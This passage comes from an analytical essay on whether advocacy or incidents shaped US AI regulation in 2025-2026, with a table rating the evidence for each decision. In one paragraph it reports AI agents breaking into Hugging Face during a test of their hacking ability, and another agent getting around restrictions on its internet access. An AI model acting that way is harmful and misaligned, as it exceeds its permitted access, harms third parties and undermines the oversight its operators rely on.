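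The industry has not given up either. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, said preemption was not an objective "for its own sake" and that companies wanted one consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would not give them that, because states could still set stricter rules.

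The election clearly improved Trahan's position. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that data-centre opponents helped Democrats win key races, but most of those opponents had probably never heard of her bill.

### Whether incidents did more than advocates

Someone who doubts that advocacy matters could point to AI companies' decisions to pause work in the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI halted more work in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and Reuters reported that the company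 had shelved a model planned for October.

These pauses were partial and temporary, and each company acted alone. Still, the companies began pausing within weeks of a serious accident, after protesters had demanded pauses for three years without getting any.

Employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Axios reported that Trump said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court.

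The July attack came too late to explain the state laws. California and New York had acted in 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's bill on 6 July, five days before the attack began. In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies had asked him to vet powerful models, Axios reported, although the White House favoured light regulation at the time. Earlier alarms did influence the sponsors. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, cited an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model.

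Advocates may still have influenced what politicians did once they were alarmed. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a crisis opens a brief "window" in which officials turn to proposals that are already available. The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern well. Its sponsors were able to introduce it ten days after the attack ended because they had published the draft in June. But a safety group had called that draft too weak, so advocates can't claim the text as entirely their own.

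It is harder to tell whether advocates influenced the accord. Safety groups had argued for outside audits since SB 1047, and Illinois had just made them compulsory. But listed companies have long had outside auditors and board committees, so a White House lawyer could have thought of both without any input from safety groups. Campaigners had also promoted the idea of a pause treaty since 2023, and the accord contains nothing like it. If advocates did supply the options, the companies and the White House seem to have chosen the mildest ones.

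*Pacing the Frontier* partly fits both explanations. Its signatories were campaigning, but the summer's events may have prompted them or made others listen. Trump also signed the accord five weeks before the election, which gave him another reason to look active. The incidents explain the timing of the autumn's decisions better than advocacy does, but they explain much less about what the decisions contained.

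### What the cases can and can't separate

The ratings in this table show how strongly the public evidence suggests that each strategy affected the result.

| Decision | Lobbying by advocates | Protest and public pressure | Electoral pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Moderate for its passage by the legislature | Weak: letters from employees and actors | None recorded |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Moderate | None recorded | None recorded |
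| RAISE Act, signed and weakened in 2025 | Moderate for its passage, weak for the final text | None recorded | Weak: attack on Bores |
| Moratorium removed, 2025 | Moderate to strong: legal analysis, coalition | Moderate: callers, parents, Bannon's show | Moderate: fear of primary voters |
| SB 315, signed in 2026 | Strong, with company support | None recorded | None recorded |
| Trahan's floor preemption proposal, 2026 | Weak | Weak: anger about data centres | Strong for the change of majority, weak for super PACs |
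| White House accord, 2026 | Weak: audits already proposed | Weak | Weak: election five weeks away |

Safety groups lobbied on nearly all of these subjects, so there is no good comparison with a similar decision they didn't lobby on. The companies also lobbied, on a larger scale. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025. The proposals also ranged from a ban on releasing dangerous models to a voluntary audit, and the less demanding ones passed more easily.

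Campaigners also choose their methods to suit the fight, organising thousands of callers when they expect to lose but not when a bill is heading for a vote of 110 to 0. Suppose advocates use only lobbying on ten easy bills, and nine pass. On ten hard bills they add a public campaign, and five pass, though only three would have passed without it. Anyone who compares only the pass rates, 50% with a campaign and 90% without, will wrongly conclude that public campaigns do harm.

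Better records could settle some of the narrower disputes. Senate lawyers usually draft amendments, so their files should show when Blackburn's staff first asked for one to delete the moratorium. If they asked before Bannon called her, that would cast serious doubt on his account. Her office's meeting and phone logs would show who raised the LawAI analysis. Interviews with her staff could establish whether they had worried about the wording before anyone called, and these are urgent because staff move on and forget. In New York, a researcher could compare each draft of Hochul's amendments with the memos that companies and safety groups sent her. A researcher could do the same for the White House accord if drafts from before and after July survive.

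A larger sample would help answer the broader question. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Researchers could record who lobbied on each bill, whether anyone protested or threatened its sponsor's seat, how much it required of companies and how much of the original text survived. Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier models, but the sample would be large enough to compare hard-fought bills with each other.
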